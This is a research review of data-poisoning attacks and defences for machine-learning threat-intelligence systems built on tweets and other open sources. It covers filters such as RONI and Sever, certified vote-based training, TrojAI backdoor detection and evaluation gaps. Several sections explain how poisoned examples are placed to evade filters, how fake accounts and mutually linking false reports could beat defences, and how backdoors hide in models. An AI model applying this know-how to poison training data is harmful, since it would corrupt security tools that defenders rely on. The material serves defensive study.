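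*AI Data Security* (2025), official guidance from the US agencies CISA and NSA and their partners, recommends that organisations record where their training data came from and protect it with checksums and digital signatures. A checksum is a short code calculated from a file, and changing the file will normally change the code. A digital signature also confirms who signed the file. These measures work well against someone who alters a dataset after its makers have approved it, as in the attacks on downloaded web pages that Carlini and colleagues described. They do nothing about a post that was false from the start, because a valid signature on a fake threat report proves only who signed it.

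Corroboration can also lead a system to reject true reports. Khurana and colleagues describe "negative" intelligence, in which an attacker denies that a genuine vulnerability exists, and contradictory reports, such as a claim that a database program has one kind of flaw when it really has another. If a system simply weighed confirmations against denials, an attacker could use fake accounts to suppress a true warning.

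One possible remedy is to give more weight to sources that an attacker can't easily imitate. Khurana and colleagues suggest that software vendors could mark reports they have verified. That would be strong evidence, but it may arrive late. Sabottke and colleagues found 13 vulnerabilities that people tweeted about before the official disclosure because of disagreements over its date. In the more dangerous of these cases, the person who found the flaw published the details a few days before the vendor had a fix ready, so a system that waited for the vendor would have been days late.

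The delay matters much less for training than for alerts. An analyst may need to see an unconfirmed post within minutes, but developers who retrain a model every few weeks can wait for the vendor's answer. They could therefore show single-source claims to analysts, clearly marked as unconfirmed, and keep them out of the training data until someone has checked them. This would preserve most of the speed of open sources and close the easiest route into the retraining loop, but the model would learn about new threats somewhat later.

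## Can training be made to tolerate false data?

Screening sources and accounts won't catch every false post, so some will reach the training data. Developers can try to find them there, limit how much any one example can influence the model, or test the finished model before using it.

### How filters clean a training set

Sanitisation is the removal of suspicious examples before training, most commonly by discarding outliers. *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) describes the usual procedure. A program turns each example into a list of numbers, such as word counts, and calculates the centre of each category. It then discards the examples farthest from the centre of their own category, for instance 5% per category, and trains on the rest. The assumption is that poison resembling genuine data does little harm, and that an attacker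 therefore has to plant examples that look different.

Such filters do restrict an attacker. Ramirez and colleagues cite an experiment with no filter, in which a single planted example raised a classifier's error on handwritten digits to between 15% and 20%.

Kantartopoulos and colleagues repaired fake-account data with a nearest-neighbour check, which compares each example's label with those of its five nearest neighbours. This kind of check can catch isolated errors, but if an attacker gets the same wrong label onto six nearly identical posts, each post has five neighbours with that label and the check finds no mismatch.

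A third method, Reject on Negative Impact (RONI), needs a set of trusted examples. The developer trains one model with a suspicious example and one without it, tests both on the trusted set, and discards the example if it lowers accuracy by more than a chosen amount. Suppose a model classifies 940 of 1,000 trusted posts correctly, and 939 after one false post is added to the training data. A difference of one post could easily be due to chance, so the developer keeps the false post, even though a hundred posts like it could together do serious damage.

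Suciu and colleagues designed their targeted attack, StingRay, with this weakness in mind. It drops any planted example that would do noticeable damage by itself. They also point out that RONI is slow on large collections because it trains extra models for every example it tests.

Another filter, called Micromodels, trains a separate model on each period of time and has the models vote on which examples are suspicious. It relies on attacks being short and contaminating only a few periods. Someone who planted a few posts every week would contaminate every period.

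### Attacks designed to pass the filters

Koh and colleagues tested five outlier filters, and none of the older attacks they tried got past all five. Many older attacks were designed without accounting for filters, and even one designed to pass two of the five largely failed against a third. The researchers then developed three attacks meant to get past all five.

The attacks place the planted examples close together, so a filter that looks for isolated examples does not flag them. They also keep the examples just inside the distance from the centre at which a filter would discard them. Koh and colleagues proved that an attacker targeting common linear classifiers with two categories needs only two distinct examples, one per category, repeated as often as necessary. Small random differences between the copies keep the defender from simply deleting duplicates.

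The table shows the error after the attacker added 3% poisoned data, using whichever of the five filters protected the model best.

| Data | Error without poison | Error with 3% poison |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten 1s and 7s | 0.7% | Little change |
| Pictures of dogs and fish | 1% | 8% |
| Enron emails, spam or legitimate | 3% | 24% |
| IMDB film reviews, positive or negative | 12% | 29% |

The Enron training set had 4,137 emails, and about 124 planted emails were enough to make the spam filter misclassify one message in four. The fastest of the three attacks took 27 seconds to raise the error rate to 17%.

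Poison that makes up 3% of the data can add 21 percentage points of error because training methods minimise a smooth loss that has no upper limit, so one badly fitted example can count for much more than one mistake. They use this loss because minimising the number of mistakes directly is very hard to compute. If training did minimise mistakes directly, Koh and colleagues note, the same amount of poison could add only about 3 points, at least on the training data. Making the model less responsive to individual examples, a common way to prevent overfitting, didn't help and often made the attacks more effective.

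These attackers had advantages that someone with fake accounts would lack. They knew the clean training data, the test data and the training procedure, and they chose both the content and the label of each planted example. When Koh and colleagues limited an attacker to adding genuine examples with the wrong label, the damage was much smaller. The planted emails were also lists of word counts, which might not have formed readable sentences. If a model is retrained on an analyst's labels, an attacker could get a text labeled "threat" by fooling the analyst, but the text would have to be readable.

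### A filter that looks at what the examples do

*Sever* (2018), which Steinhardt helped to develop, is a stronger filter from the same year. It first trains a model on all the data, then calculates each example's gradient, the direction in which the model's parameters would have to change to fit that example better. Poisoned examples have to move the parameters away from where the clean data would put them, so their gradients tend to stand out along one direction even if their contents look ordinary. Sever finds the direction in which the gradients vary most, removes the examples that lie furthest along it, and trains the model again.

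The researchers tested Sever on the Enron emails with attacks generated by Koh and colleagues' method. With 1% poison, Sever's worst error was 7.3%, while the other filters' worst errors were between 13% and 20%. With 3% poison, Sever's worst error rose to 13.5%. Some planted emails had escaped because the poisoned model classified them correctly, so their gradient was zero. The filter could detect them only after it had removed others. A third round of filtering reduced the error to 7.4% or less for the six attacks that had done the most damage.

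This is a large improvement, but the error is still more than twice that of the clean model. The researchers also used the true share of poison, which a real defender wouldn't know, to decide how many emails to remove. They reported the attack settings that hurt Sever most, but their attack method was designed to evade older filters. Koh and colleagues called the results promising and suggested that someone should attack Sever itself.

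Some later evidence supports it. *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (2022) describes an attack that got past a filter based on each example's estimated influence on the model, but Sever greatly weakened it. That test used handwritten digits. *Not All Poisons are Created Equal* (2022) repeats the earlier conclusion that an attacker can easily break the more common filters by placing poisoned examples near one another.

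### Why a filter may discard new threats

The first reports of a new threat are outliers too. They may contain unfamiliar names and unusual combinations of words, and come from only one or two people. A filter that discards the most unusual posts can't tell these reports from planted ones. An attacker can even make fakes look less unusual than the first honest report by surrounding each fake with near-copies. The developers of SYNAPSE kept outliers for this reason when they grouped posts for analysts.

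A filter could remove genuine examples from the exploit predictor's training data. Attackers had exploited only 77 of the 5,865 vulnerabilities in that data, so discarding the least typical 5% of each category would remove about four of the 77. Heartbleed could be among them if the filter took the number of tweets into account, because it drew far more tweets than most.

Koh and colleagues regard it as an open question whether a small trusted set can stop attackers without also rejecting genuine examples that resemble nothing in it. RONI should reject fewer of these examples than a distance-based filter, because a post about a new subject may have no effect on the answers to old questions. But once someone finds a flaw in a software library previously considered harmless, the library's name becomes a sign of danger. Reports of the flaw would then conflict with older trusted posts that mention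 the library, and RONI might reject the reports for lowering accuracy.

Most of this harm is probably temporary. After a few days, many people may be discussing the threat, so posts about it would no longer look unusual. Removing outliers can also improve a model that nobody has attacked, as it did with a drug discovery dataset in the Sever study. In threat intelligence, though, the first few days of a threat matter most. A developer could send the discarded posts to an analyst instead of deleting them, but an attacker could then flood the analyst with unusual posts.

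### A vote among separately trained models

A certified defence is a training method with a proof that a stated number of false examples cannot change a prediction. It doesn't try to identify those examples. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) splits the training data into parts by a fixed rule, trains one model on each part, and combines their predictions by vote.

A hash function assigns each example to a part using a number calculated from that example alone, so the assignment doesn't depend on what else is in the collection. If an attacker adds a post, it goes into one part and affects one model, while the others train on the same data as before. The training must also be repeatable, so that the same data always produce the same model.

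A planted post can thus change at most one vote. If that vote moves from the winner to the runner-up, the gap between them shrinks by two. With two categories and an odd number of models, the number of planted posts that cannot change the result is

$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{n_1 - n_2}{2} \right\rfloor$$

where *n*₁ is the number of votes for the winner, *n*₂ is the number for the runner-up, and the brackets mean rounding down.

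Suppose 251 models classify a post, and 190 vote "threat" while 61 vote "irrelevant". The gap is 129, so *r* is 64. If an attacker switched 64 votes from "threat" to "irrelevant", "threat" would still win by 126 to 125. If the attacker switched 65, "threat" would lose by 125 to 126.

The guarantee applies to each answer separately, so a post that splits the models 130 to 121 has a limit of only four false posts. It also covers false posts already in the data, so the developer doesn't need a clean collection to rely on it. If the data contain up to 64 false posts, a vote of 190 to 61 proves that the models would have reached the same answer without them. That answer could still be wrong, because the models can make mistakes without any poison.

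*On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) notes that the guarantee also covers backdoors if the trigger wouldn't fool a model trained on clean data. The guarantee doesn't cover evasion.

### Sixty-five accounts for a dollar

Someone with fake accounts could easily exceed a limit of 64 posts, since four accounts with 20 posts each would publish 80. The developer could instead split the data by account, putting everything from one account in the same part. Each account could then change only one vote, however much it posted, and the attacker would need at least 65 accounts.

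At the bulk prices Suciu lists, 65 accounts would have cost about $1.11 in 2015 and $10.40 in 2021. The vote and these costs are illustrative and don't come from Levine and Feizi or Suciu.

An attacker who exceeds the limit may still fail. The 65 accounts would all have to go into different parts, each belonging to a model that had voted "threat". If the attacker couldn't predict the rule, 65 accounts would reach only about 43 of those 190 models on average, and the attacker would need about 105 accounts to reach 65 models. Those 105 accounts would still have cost less than $2 in 2015.

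The attacker would also have to change the answer of every model they reached. If the 31,281 labelled tweets from the retraining experiment were split evenly, each model would learn from about 125, and one false tweet among them might not change its answer. Splitting by account makes it easier for the attacker to change a model's answer, because a single account could fill its part of the data with hundreds of false posts. The developer could limit the number of posts per account to counter this.

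### What the guarantee costs

Dividing the data leaves each model with less to learn from. Levine and Feizi tested their method on three collections of images. The last column shows how many planted images there can be with half of the test images still certain to get the correct answer.

| Images | Parts | Images per part | Accuracy without poison | Planted images tolerated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
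| Handwritten digits | 1,200 | 50 | 96% | 448 |
| Traffic signs | 50 | 784 | 89% | 20 |
| Traffic signs | 100 | 392 | 56% | 4 |
| Everyday objects and animals | 50 | 1,000 | 70% | 9 |
| Everyday objects and animals | 250 | 200 | 56% | 5 |

Handwritten digits are so easy to recognise that 50 examples are enough to train a useful model. On the harder images, using more parts weakened the guarantee. With 250 parts, the average model recognised only 35% of the everyday images, so the votes were scattered and the winning answer's lead was small.

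Threat data may be even less suitable, because real threats are often rare. If a developer split the 5,865 vulnerabilities in the exploit predictor into 251 parts, about three-quarters of the parts would contain none of the 77 exploited ones, and the models trained on those parts would have no example of an exploited vulnerability. With 11 parts, each would contain seven exploited vulnerabilities on average, but even a unanimous vote would then tolerate only five changed votes.

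Splitting by account also requires many accounts. SYNAPSE followed 80, which allows at most 80 parts, so training could tolerate no more than 40 hostile accounts. This is less of a drawback because it is much harder for an attacker to get an account onto a chosen list.

The guarantee is much stronger if the attacker can change only labels. Each model can then learn general patterns from all the unlabelled images and needs labels only from its own part. With 250 parts, this version was 90% accurate on the everyday images and tolerated 124 changed labels. This version could help a developer who trusts the posts but not the people paid to label them, though it offers no guarantee against planted posts.

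A better method might not raise these limits by much. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) argues that if its conjecture is true, a vote among models that learn as efficiently as possible comes within a constant factor of the best achievable protection. In that case, better models would help more than a better way of counting votes. For now, the guarantee is far too small for some of the attacks researchers have simulated. The first batch of fakes in Shafee and colleagues' retraining experiment had 500 texts, while a vote among 251 models can never tolerate more than 125 planted posts.

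### Checks before a new model goes into use

A developer can test each retrained model on trusted examples that never pass through the retraining loop. In the experiment by Shafee and colleagues, recall fell from 93% after the first batch of fakes to 90% after the third. On a trusted set with 100 real threats, that would mean three more missed threats, which a developer might easily ignore, while on a set with 1,000 it would mean 30. Trusted sets also become outdated, and a developer can't use an old one to check whether the model recognises this month's attacks.

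Trusted tests mostly miss targeted attacks and backdoors, as explained earlier. A developer could also run the new model beside the old one for a while and inspect the posts they disagree on. This might reveal a targeted attack if the stream already included posts about the target, but it wouldn't reveal a backdoor whose trigger hadn't yet appeared.

Waiting for vendors to confirm reports before retraining also gives platforms time to remove fake accounts. This delay works well with a limit on how much each account may contribute. At 20 posts per account, the first 500 fake posts in the experiment would require 25 accounts. If each account could contribute only one post to each round of retraining, the same posts would require 500 accounts, which would cost about $80 at the 2021 price. The limit would also discard most of what the best genuine sources write, unless the developer exempted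 a few trusted accounts.

If a new model does worse, the developer can return to an earlier one. Suppose the rule in that experiment had been to stop when F1 fell more than five points below its first-round value of 0.93. The developer would have stopped after the fourth round, when F1 was 0.86 and the training data held 6,000 fakes. Going back to the third model would help little if 4,500 fakes stayed in the data for the next round. A useful rollback therefore has to restore the data as well as the model. Restoring the data would also remove genuine reports from the same period, unless the developer knew which accounts to exclude.

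Suciu and colleagues developed a version of RONI that could help with this search. The developer starts from one known mistake, such as a missed threat, and trains many small models on random samples of the data, keeping the samples whose models classify the case correctly. The developer then adds one suspicious example to each sample, retrains, and sees how often the answer becomes wrong. The method can find examples that harm a single prediction even if they don't lower overall accuracy. But someone must notice the mistake first, and the method may miss examples that do harm only in combination, as StingRay's do.

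### Can inspection reveal a backdoor?

TrojAI, a programme of the US intelligence research agency IARPA, studied how to find backdoors in finished models. It began in 2020, and Reese and colleagues published its final report in January 2026. It focused on finished models because many organisations get them from suppliers and never see the training data. It did not cover methods for finding poisoned examples in a collection.

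Weight analysis, one of two approaches to detecting backdoors, looks for statistical irregularities in a model's parameters. It is fast because it doesn't require running the model, and it works best on small models when the inspector has other models for comparison. In large models, the traces of a backdoor are too faint to stand out.

Trigger inversion works backwards from the model's behaviour. For a threat classifier, the program would search for a short phrase that makes the classifier label almost any threat report "irrelevant". Reese and colleagues consider this arguably the most successful approach in the programme's competitions, especially as the models grew larger, but it takes a lot of computing. A vocabulary of 50,000 words allows 125 trillion three-word phrases, too many to try one by one.

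The search is even harder in large language models, because a trigger can be an abstract idea or the course of a conversation. Reese and colleagues conclude that traditional detection methods are not feasible for these models. They also found that a detector built for one kind of model, such as an image classifier, often failed on another and took a lot of work to adapt.

An inspector may also find a trigger that nobody planted. A model that has seen cows only on grass may rely on the grass to recognise them, and an attacker can exploit that shortcut like a planted backdoor. Reese and colleagues call such shortcuts "natural" trojans. The exploit predictor might have learned one from Symantec's lack of a Linux product. If the word "Linux" lowered a vulnerability's score, an inspector couldn't tell from the model alone whether an attacker or a gap in the labels was responsible, but the developer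 would want to correct it either way.

The small classifiers common in threat monitoring are probably easier to inspect than a chatbot. Reese and colleagues recommend that organisations have a dedicated team or certification body test models before critical use. They also recommend combining several safeguards, including checks on where data and models came from, filters on a deployed model's inputs, and continued monitoring of its behaviour. Because nobody can yet remove a backdoor reliably, an organisation should also keep an earlier version of the model to restore.

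### Which methods have researchers tested on open-source intelligence?

Much of the evidence comes from other kinds of data.

| Method | Data or models in the tests |
|---|---|
| Outlier filters | Emails, film reviews, images, malware files, Twitter accounts |
| Nearest-neighbour label repair | Details of Twitter accounts |
| Sever | Emails, drug discovery data, handwritten digits, artificial data |
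| Vote among separately trained models | Images |
| Backdoor detectors from TrojAI | Models for images, text, cybersecurity and learning by trial and error |

The tests on Twitter accounts used public data, but the classifiers had to recognise fake accounts, not threats. Suciu and colleagues came closest to a test on open-source intelligence. They analysed how the StingRay attack gets past RONI and Micromodels, and one of the four systems they attacked was an exploit predictor that learns from tweets. StingRay's low success rate on that system seems to be due more to the vulnerability databases than to any filter on the training data.

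## Why is research on the robustness of these systems still at an early stage?

A systematic review of AI for open-source intelligence, published in the *International Journal of Information Security* in 2024, also found little work on poisoning. The researchers searched six academic databases and papers' reference lists for work that combined OSINT or "cyber reconnaissance" with machine learning or AI, and selected 163 studies from 2011 to 2021. Eighty of these (49%) used Twitter data, but the review leaves robustness against poisoning and fake accounts to future research and mentions only one team that planned to test it.

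### A test left for later

Riebe, Wirth and colleagues (2021) set out the same plan for their own alert system in *CySecAlert*. They intended to study its security against "hacked or fake accounts" and the risk of model poisoning, but the paper mentions this only in one sentence on future work and includes no such test.

CySecAlert is meant for computer emergency response teams, which coordinate responses to cyberattacks. It follows 170 Twitter accounts drawn from six published lists of security experts. A classifier discards irrelevant tweets, and another program groups the rest by topic and sends an alert when a group is large enough. On two labelled sets of tweets, the system found 90% and 94% of the relevant events, and 5% and 15% of its alerts were wrong.

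An attacker could read the same expert lists and decide which accounts to hijack. In the tested setup, an alert depended on the number of tweets in a group, not the number of authors, so one hijacked account might trigger an alert with about half a dozen differently worded posts. An operator could prevent this by setting the system to require that several experts mention the topic.

The classifier is trained on only 600 labelled tweets, so six wrong labels would affect 1% of its training data. The program selects the tweets it classifies with the least confidence for a person to label, which saves a lot of work. But this might let an attacker get more posts into the training set by writing ambiguous ones.

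The paper's speed test allows a rough estimate of how large a flooding attack would need to be. Riebe and colleagues considered a busy period in which 8,000 accounts post 20,000 tweets in 15 minutes, about 2,000 of them relevant. They estimated that an ordinary desktop computer would need 17.5 seconds to classify the tweets and 840 seconds to group the relevant ones, which leaves 42.5 seconds of the 15 minutes. Grouping takes 0.42 seconds per relevant tweet, so about 100 more would make the system miss its deadline. A faster computer would raise this limit, and 170 accounts would normally post far fewer relevant tweets in that time.

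### Earlier tests that later studies overlooked

Research on these attacks is older than the review suggests. Sabottke and colleagues simulated fake accounts in 2015, six years before Riebe and colleagues published CySecAlert. Riebe and colleagues cite the 2015 study for the size of Twitter's security community and the 15-minute deadline, but not for its simulated attacks.

The review's passage on poisoning discusses the fake threat reports by Ranade and colleagues. It doesn't mention the 2015 attacks or the credibility filter that Khurana and colleagues published in 2018. In January 2026, Shafee and colleagues wrote that little research directly investigates text-based attacks on threat-intelligence systems. Their discussion of related work also omits the 2015 and 2018 studies.

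*Predicting Exploitation of Disclosed Software Vulnerabilities Using Open-source Data* (2017) discusses the simulated attacks of 2015 but calls their likely impact "modest". This is generous, since the predictor raised four false alerts for each correct one under the strongest attack.

One reason for these omissions may be that the work appears under different names, such as exploit prediction, malware detection, bot detection and retrieval-augmented generation. None of the search terms in the 2024 review referred to attacks. Arazzi and colleagues did search for "adversarial attack", and their 2023 survey has a section on the subject, but they excluded papers published before 2018. They list 18 earlier surveys of related topics and mark only two as covering adversarial attacks.

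This research is still at an early stage in the sense that its results build little on one another. Researchers have known about the threat for more than a decade, but new teams often build new systems and new attacks, so it's hard to tell whether systems have become any safer.

### Accuracy on clean data

Developers mostly compare their systems by how well they sort ordinary posts. Riebe and colleagues compare CySecAlert with 15 earlier systems by how each collects tweets and detects events, but not by how it handles false tweets. Five standard measures, including accuracy, precision and recall, made up nearly half of all the measures used by the studies in the 2024 review. The reviewers asked five questions about the quality of each study, on matters such as peer review and repeatable methods, but none about attackers.

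The review cites a different standard from the RAND Corporation, a US research organisation, which proposes judging an intelligence system by its value to the next stage of the intelligence cycle. A system that is right 99% of the time can still fail if the remaining errors are catastrophic. By this standard, researchers would have to ask what an analyst does with a false alert and what happens to the alert afterwards. But none of the 163 studies examined the evaluation stage, where a retraining loop begins.

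Good results on clean data can also be misleading. The specialised network that Shafee and colleagues attacked does well on ordinary tweets, but they also tested it on a mixture of 11,074 real threat reports, 5,000 ordinary harmless texts and 5,000 fakes. There, the area under the ROC curve was 0.52, little better than guessing. If the network recognised the ordinary texts as well as usual, it must have rated most of the fakes as more threatening than most of the real reports.

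### Why researchers still use tweets from 2016

Shafee and colleagues built most of their experiment on tweets from 2016 to 2018. They explain that they knew of no other public collection with both a relevance label for each text and hand-marked details such as product names. They needed these details to create tweets with swapped facts. Using the same tweets that had trained the target network also kept the experiment consistent.

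The newer collection, AnnoCTR, covers 2020 to 2024 but was used only to test whether fakes could fool a classifier. It contains only security texts, so a classifier can't learn from it how to tell relevant texts from irrelevant ones.

The lack of data doesn't fully explain the choice, though. The fakes in the retraining test needed no hand-marked details, so a newer collection with only relevance labels might have been enough for that test. Riebe and colleagues labelled 13,305 tweets from December 2019 and May 2020 for relevance and promised to publish them.

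A bigger problem is that collections like this one record whether a tweet is relevant, not whether it is true. Relevance is much easier to label. Two people who labelled the CySecAlert tweets had a Cohen's kappa of 0.93 to 0.94, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The students who judged credibility for Khurana and colleagues, however, disagreed about many posts. The two projects used different rules for agreement, but the contrast suggests why developers prefer relevance labels.

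Truth labels would also need dates, because a claim may be unconfirmed on Monday and confirmed on Friday. A test that gives the system Friday's label on Monday makes the task too easy.

### Access to posts

The reviewers think researchers favour Twitter because its posts were once easy to collect. In the 2017 study, for example, researchers collected tweets containing "CVE" for the first five months of 2016 through an interface that provided up to 1% of all Twitter traffic. Tweets about vulnerabilities made up far less than that, so the researchers could reasonably assume they had collected them all.

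In 2023 Twitter ended free access to its programming interface, and Reddit began charging large users for data. Repeating the 2015 or 2016 collection now takes money as well as time, which makes old collections more attractive to researchers. The charges also make it harder to study current fake accounts, whose habits may have changed since those collections were made.

The studies in the review end in 2021, before access to tweets narrowed, so narrower access can't explain the lack of earlier research. Other data disappeared even while tweets were free. The 2017 study couldn't exactly repeat any earlier work on exploit prediction, partly because one of the main sources, the Open Source Vulnerability Database, was no longer public.

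### Hidden attacks and shared sources

Shafee and colleagues write that confirmed poisoning of threat-intelligence platforms is "rarely disclosed publicly". It is unknown whether many such attacks occur. Either way, researchers have no collection of real poisoned examples from these platforms to test defences against. They have to invent both the attacks and the defences, so their results depend on which attacks they think of.

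Planting fakes on a public platform would be a more realistic test, but it would also affect people who hadn't agreed to it. Organisations share threat intelligence, so a false report might end up in many systems, as Kaspersky's false verdicts did.

The 2024 review raises the same problem for penetration testing, in which a client hires specialists to attack its own systems. The reviewers excluded the fake reports by Ranade and colleagues from their count of research for penetration testers because such an attack would reach many companies and organisations. A client can't consent on behalf of everyone else who reads the same source.

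Researchers can avoid most of this harm by adding the fakes to a private copy of the stream after collection. They can then see what the model learns, but not whether the platform would have removed the accounts, real users would have contradicted the claims, or other people would have repeated them. A company could run such a test on its own archive, but it would have little reason to publish an embarrassing result.

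### Tests borrowed from other fields

General research on poisoning could fill some of the gap, but much of it concerns images or ordinary text. Even *AuthRank*, which is about threat intelligence, uses general-knowledge questions from MS MARCO for its main test. Its credibility score often improved accuracy by about 10–15% when there were one to five false documents per question.

Most of those questions have settled answers supported by genuine documents, so the main test leaves out new threats that nobody has written about yet, which is the situation that most favours an attacker.

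Shafee and colleagues compare their work with four other studies of methods for generating deceptive text. They report that all four tested whether the text fooled a single model, and that none measured what happened in later stages such as human review and retraining.

### What would an adequate test contain?

A realistic test would train the model on older data and test it on newer data. The 2017 study shows how much difference this makes when predicting which of 38,129 vulnerabilities published between 2009 and 2015 had demonstration code in a public archive.

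| How the researchers divided the data | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomly | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.69 |
| Training before 2015, testing on 2015 | 0.47 | 0.34 | 0.39 |
| Retraining every six months, testing on the next six | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.56 |

Part of the fall from 0.69 to 0.39 came from a lower share of vulnerabilities with demonstration code, which was 9.3% in the later test set and 16.7% in the random one. The researchers calculated that this difference couldn't explain most of the fall. Descriptions of vulnerabilities change over time, and a random split exposes the model to later vocabulary during training.

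This model's F1 fell by 0.30 even though no one attacked it. In the seven rounds of retraining by Shafee and colleagues, F1 fell by 0.36. Without an unpoisoned copy of the model to compare against, researchers could mistake ordinary change for the effect of an attack.

The test should also leave out cases that need no prediction. In the 2017 study, looking up existing demonstration code in the archive would have found 59% of the positive cases with no false alarms. When the researchers removed vulnerabilities whose demonstration code existed before the vulnerability was disclosed, F1 fell to 0.05. An attack that damages predictions about the removed cases would do little practical harm, because a search of the archive gives the answer.

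#### A budget in accounts and money

Many studies describe an attack by the share of training data it poisons, but that share is a poor measure of how difficult the attack is. One per cent of CySecAlert's training set is six tweets, while one per cent of the files in Severi and colleagues' main experiment is 6,000 programs. The six tweets might still be harder to plant if the attacker first had to hijack a listed expert's account.

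A useful attack budget would list the number and type of accounts, the posts per account, the duration of the attack and the price. Sabottke and colleagues priced their simpler accounts in 2015. Shafee and colleagues' section on attack costs contains no prices or numbers of accounts. They note that the cost of generating text rises in proportion to the number of texts, and that poisoning takes the most effort because the attacker has to sustain it for a long time.

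#### An attacker who knows the defence

Koh and colleagues showed that outlier filters could fail badly once an attacker planned for them. The test of *AuthRank* assumes the opposite, an attacker who is "unaware of the authority layer". Its score shows why this matters. It starts from PageRank, a method Google used to rank web pages by the links they receive:

$$\alpha(i) = \frac{0.15}{n} + 0.85 \sum_{j} \frac{w_{ji}}{\sum_{k} w_{jk}} \, \alpha(j)$$

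Here *α*(*i*) is the score of document *i*, *n* is the number of documents, and *w*ⱼᵢ is the strength of the link from document *j* to document *i*. The sum covers the documents that link to *i*. Threat reports rarely cite one another, so a language model infers the links. It links a newer document to an older one if the newer one seems to continue the older one's discussion.

A document with no links to it scores 0.15/*n*. Suppose an attacker publishes a false report and then a second one that continues it and links only to it. The first report's score rises by 85%, from 0.15/*n* to 0.15/*n* + 0.85 × 0.15/*n*, or about 0.28/*n*. An attacker who knew about the score could publish a series of reports that support one another.

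The final score also depends on the author's earlier documents, which would make new accounts less useful to an attacker. But the researchers noticed that their program sometimes linked genuine documents to false ones, because the false ones also contained correct facts. Testing the program against an informed attacker would show how far these links could be exploited.

#### The cost of lost true reports

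The same formula can also put an honest first report of a new threat at a disadvantage, because the report has no links yet and so starts at 0.15/*n* too. An older document with one link, like the false report above, starts with a score 85% higher. The *AuthRank* researchers reduce the scores of old documents to offset this, but in their tests the reduction was only one percentage point for each month after a chosen period. After 12 such months, the older document would still score 63% higher than the new report, before any adjustment for their authors.

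A test of a defence should count how many genuine reports it removes or ranks too low to be read, and measure how long it delays the rest. It should count first reports separately because they are the main reason for using open sources. CySecAlert requires several tweets to mention a topic before it issues a warning, which offers some protection against a single fake tweet but delays the warning. Riebe and colleagues measured how quickly the software processes tweets, but they did not measure this delay.

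A test should also check what the open source adds. In the 2017 study, tweets were no better than official vulnerability descriptions for predicting demonstration code. If that were generally true, a developer could avoid the risk by not using Twitter. But Suciu later found that words from tweets were far more useful than vulnerability databases for predicting exploitation in real attacks, so the value of tweets seems to depend on the task and the data.

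### Recent benchmarks

Newer benchmarks are closer to analysts' real work, but they don't yet test robustness to poisoned data. *CyberThreat-Eval* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) points out that analysts rarely face the multiple-choice questions used in many earlier benchmarks. Its expert-annotated tasks cover choosing which reports deserve attention, searching for more information and drafting a finished report. The published summary describes the limits of current language models on these tasks but mentions no planted false reports. The paper also presents a system that improves through repeated expert feedback, so it would be useful to know what happens when an expert approves something false.

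*Uncovering Vulnerabilities of LLM-Assisted Cyber Threat Intelligence* (2025) uses large benchmarks and real threat reports to identify three weaknesses in language models: they rely on misleading correlations, have trouble with contradictory knowledge and generalise poorly. These weaknesses appear even without an attacker, although someone who planted contradictory reports could presumably make the second weakness worse.

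A benchmark like *CyberThreat-Eval* could be a good starting point for a poisoning test, because experts have already annotated its tasks. Researchers could add false reports with publication dates and invented authors, give the attacker a fixed budget, and see which reports a system selects for attention. To study retraining, they would also need several months of material in its original order.
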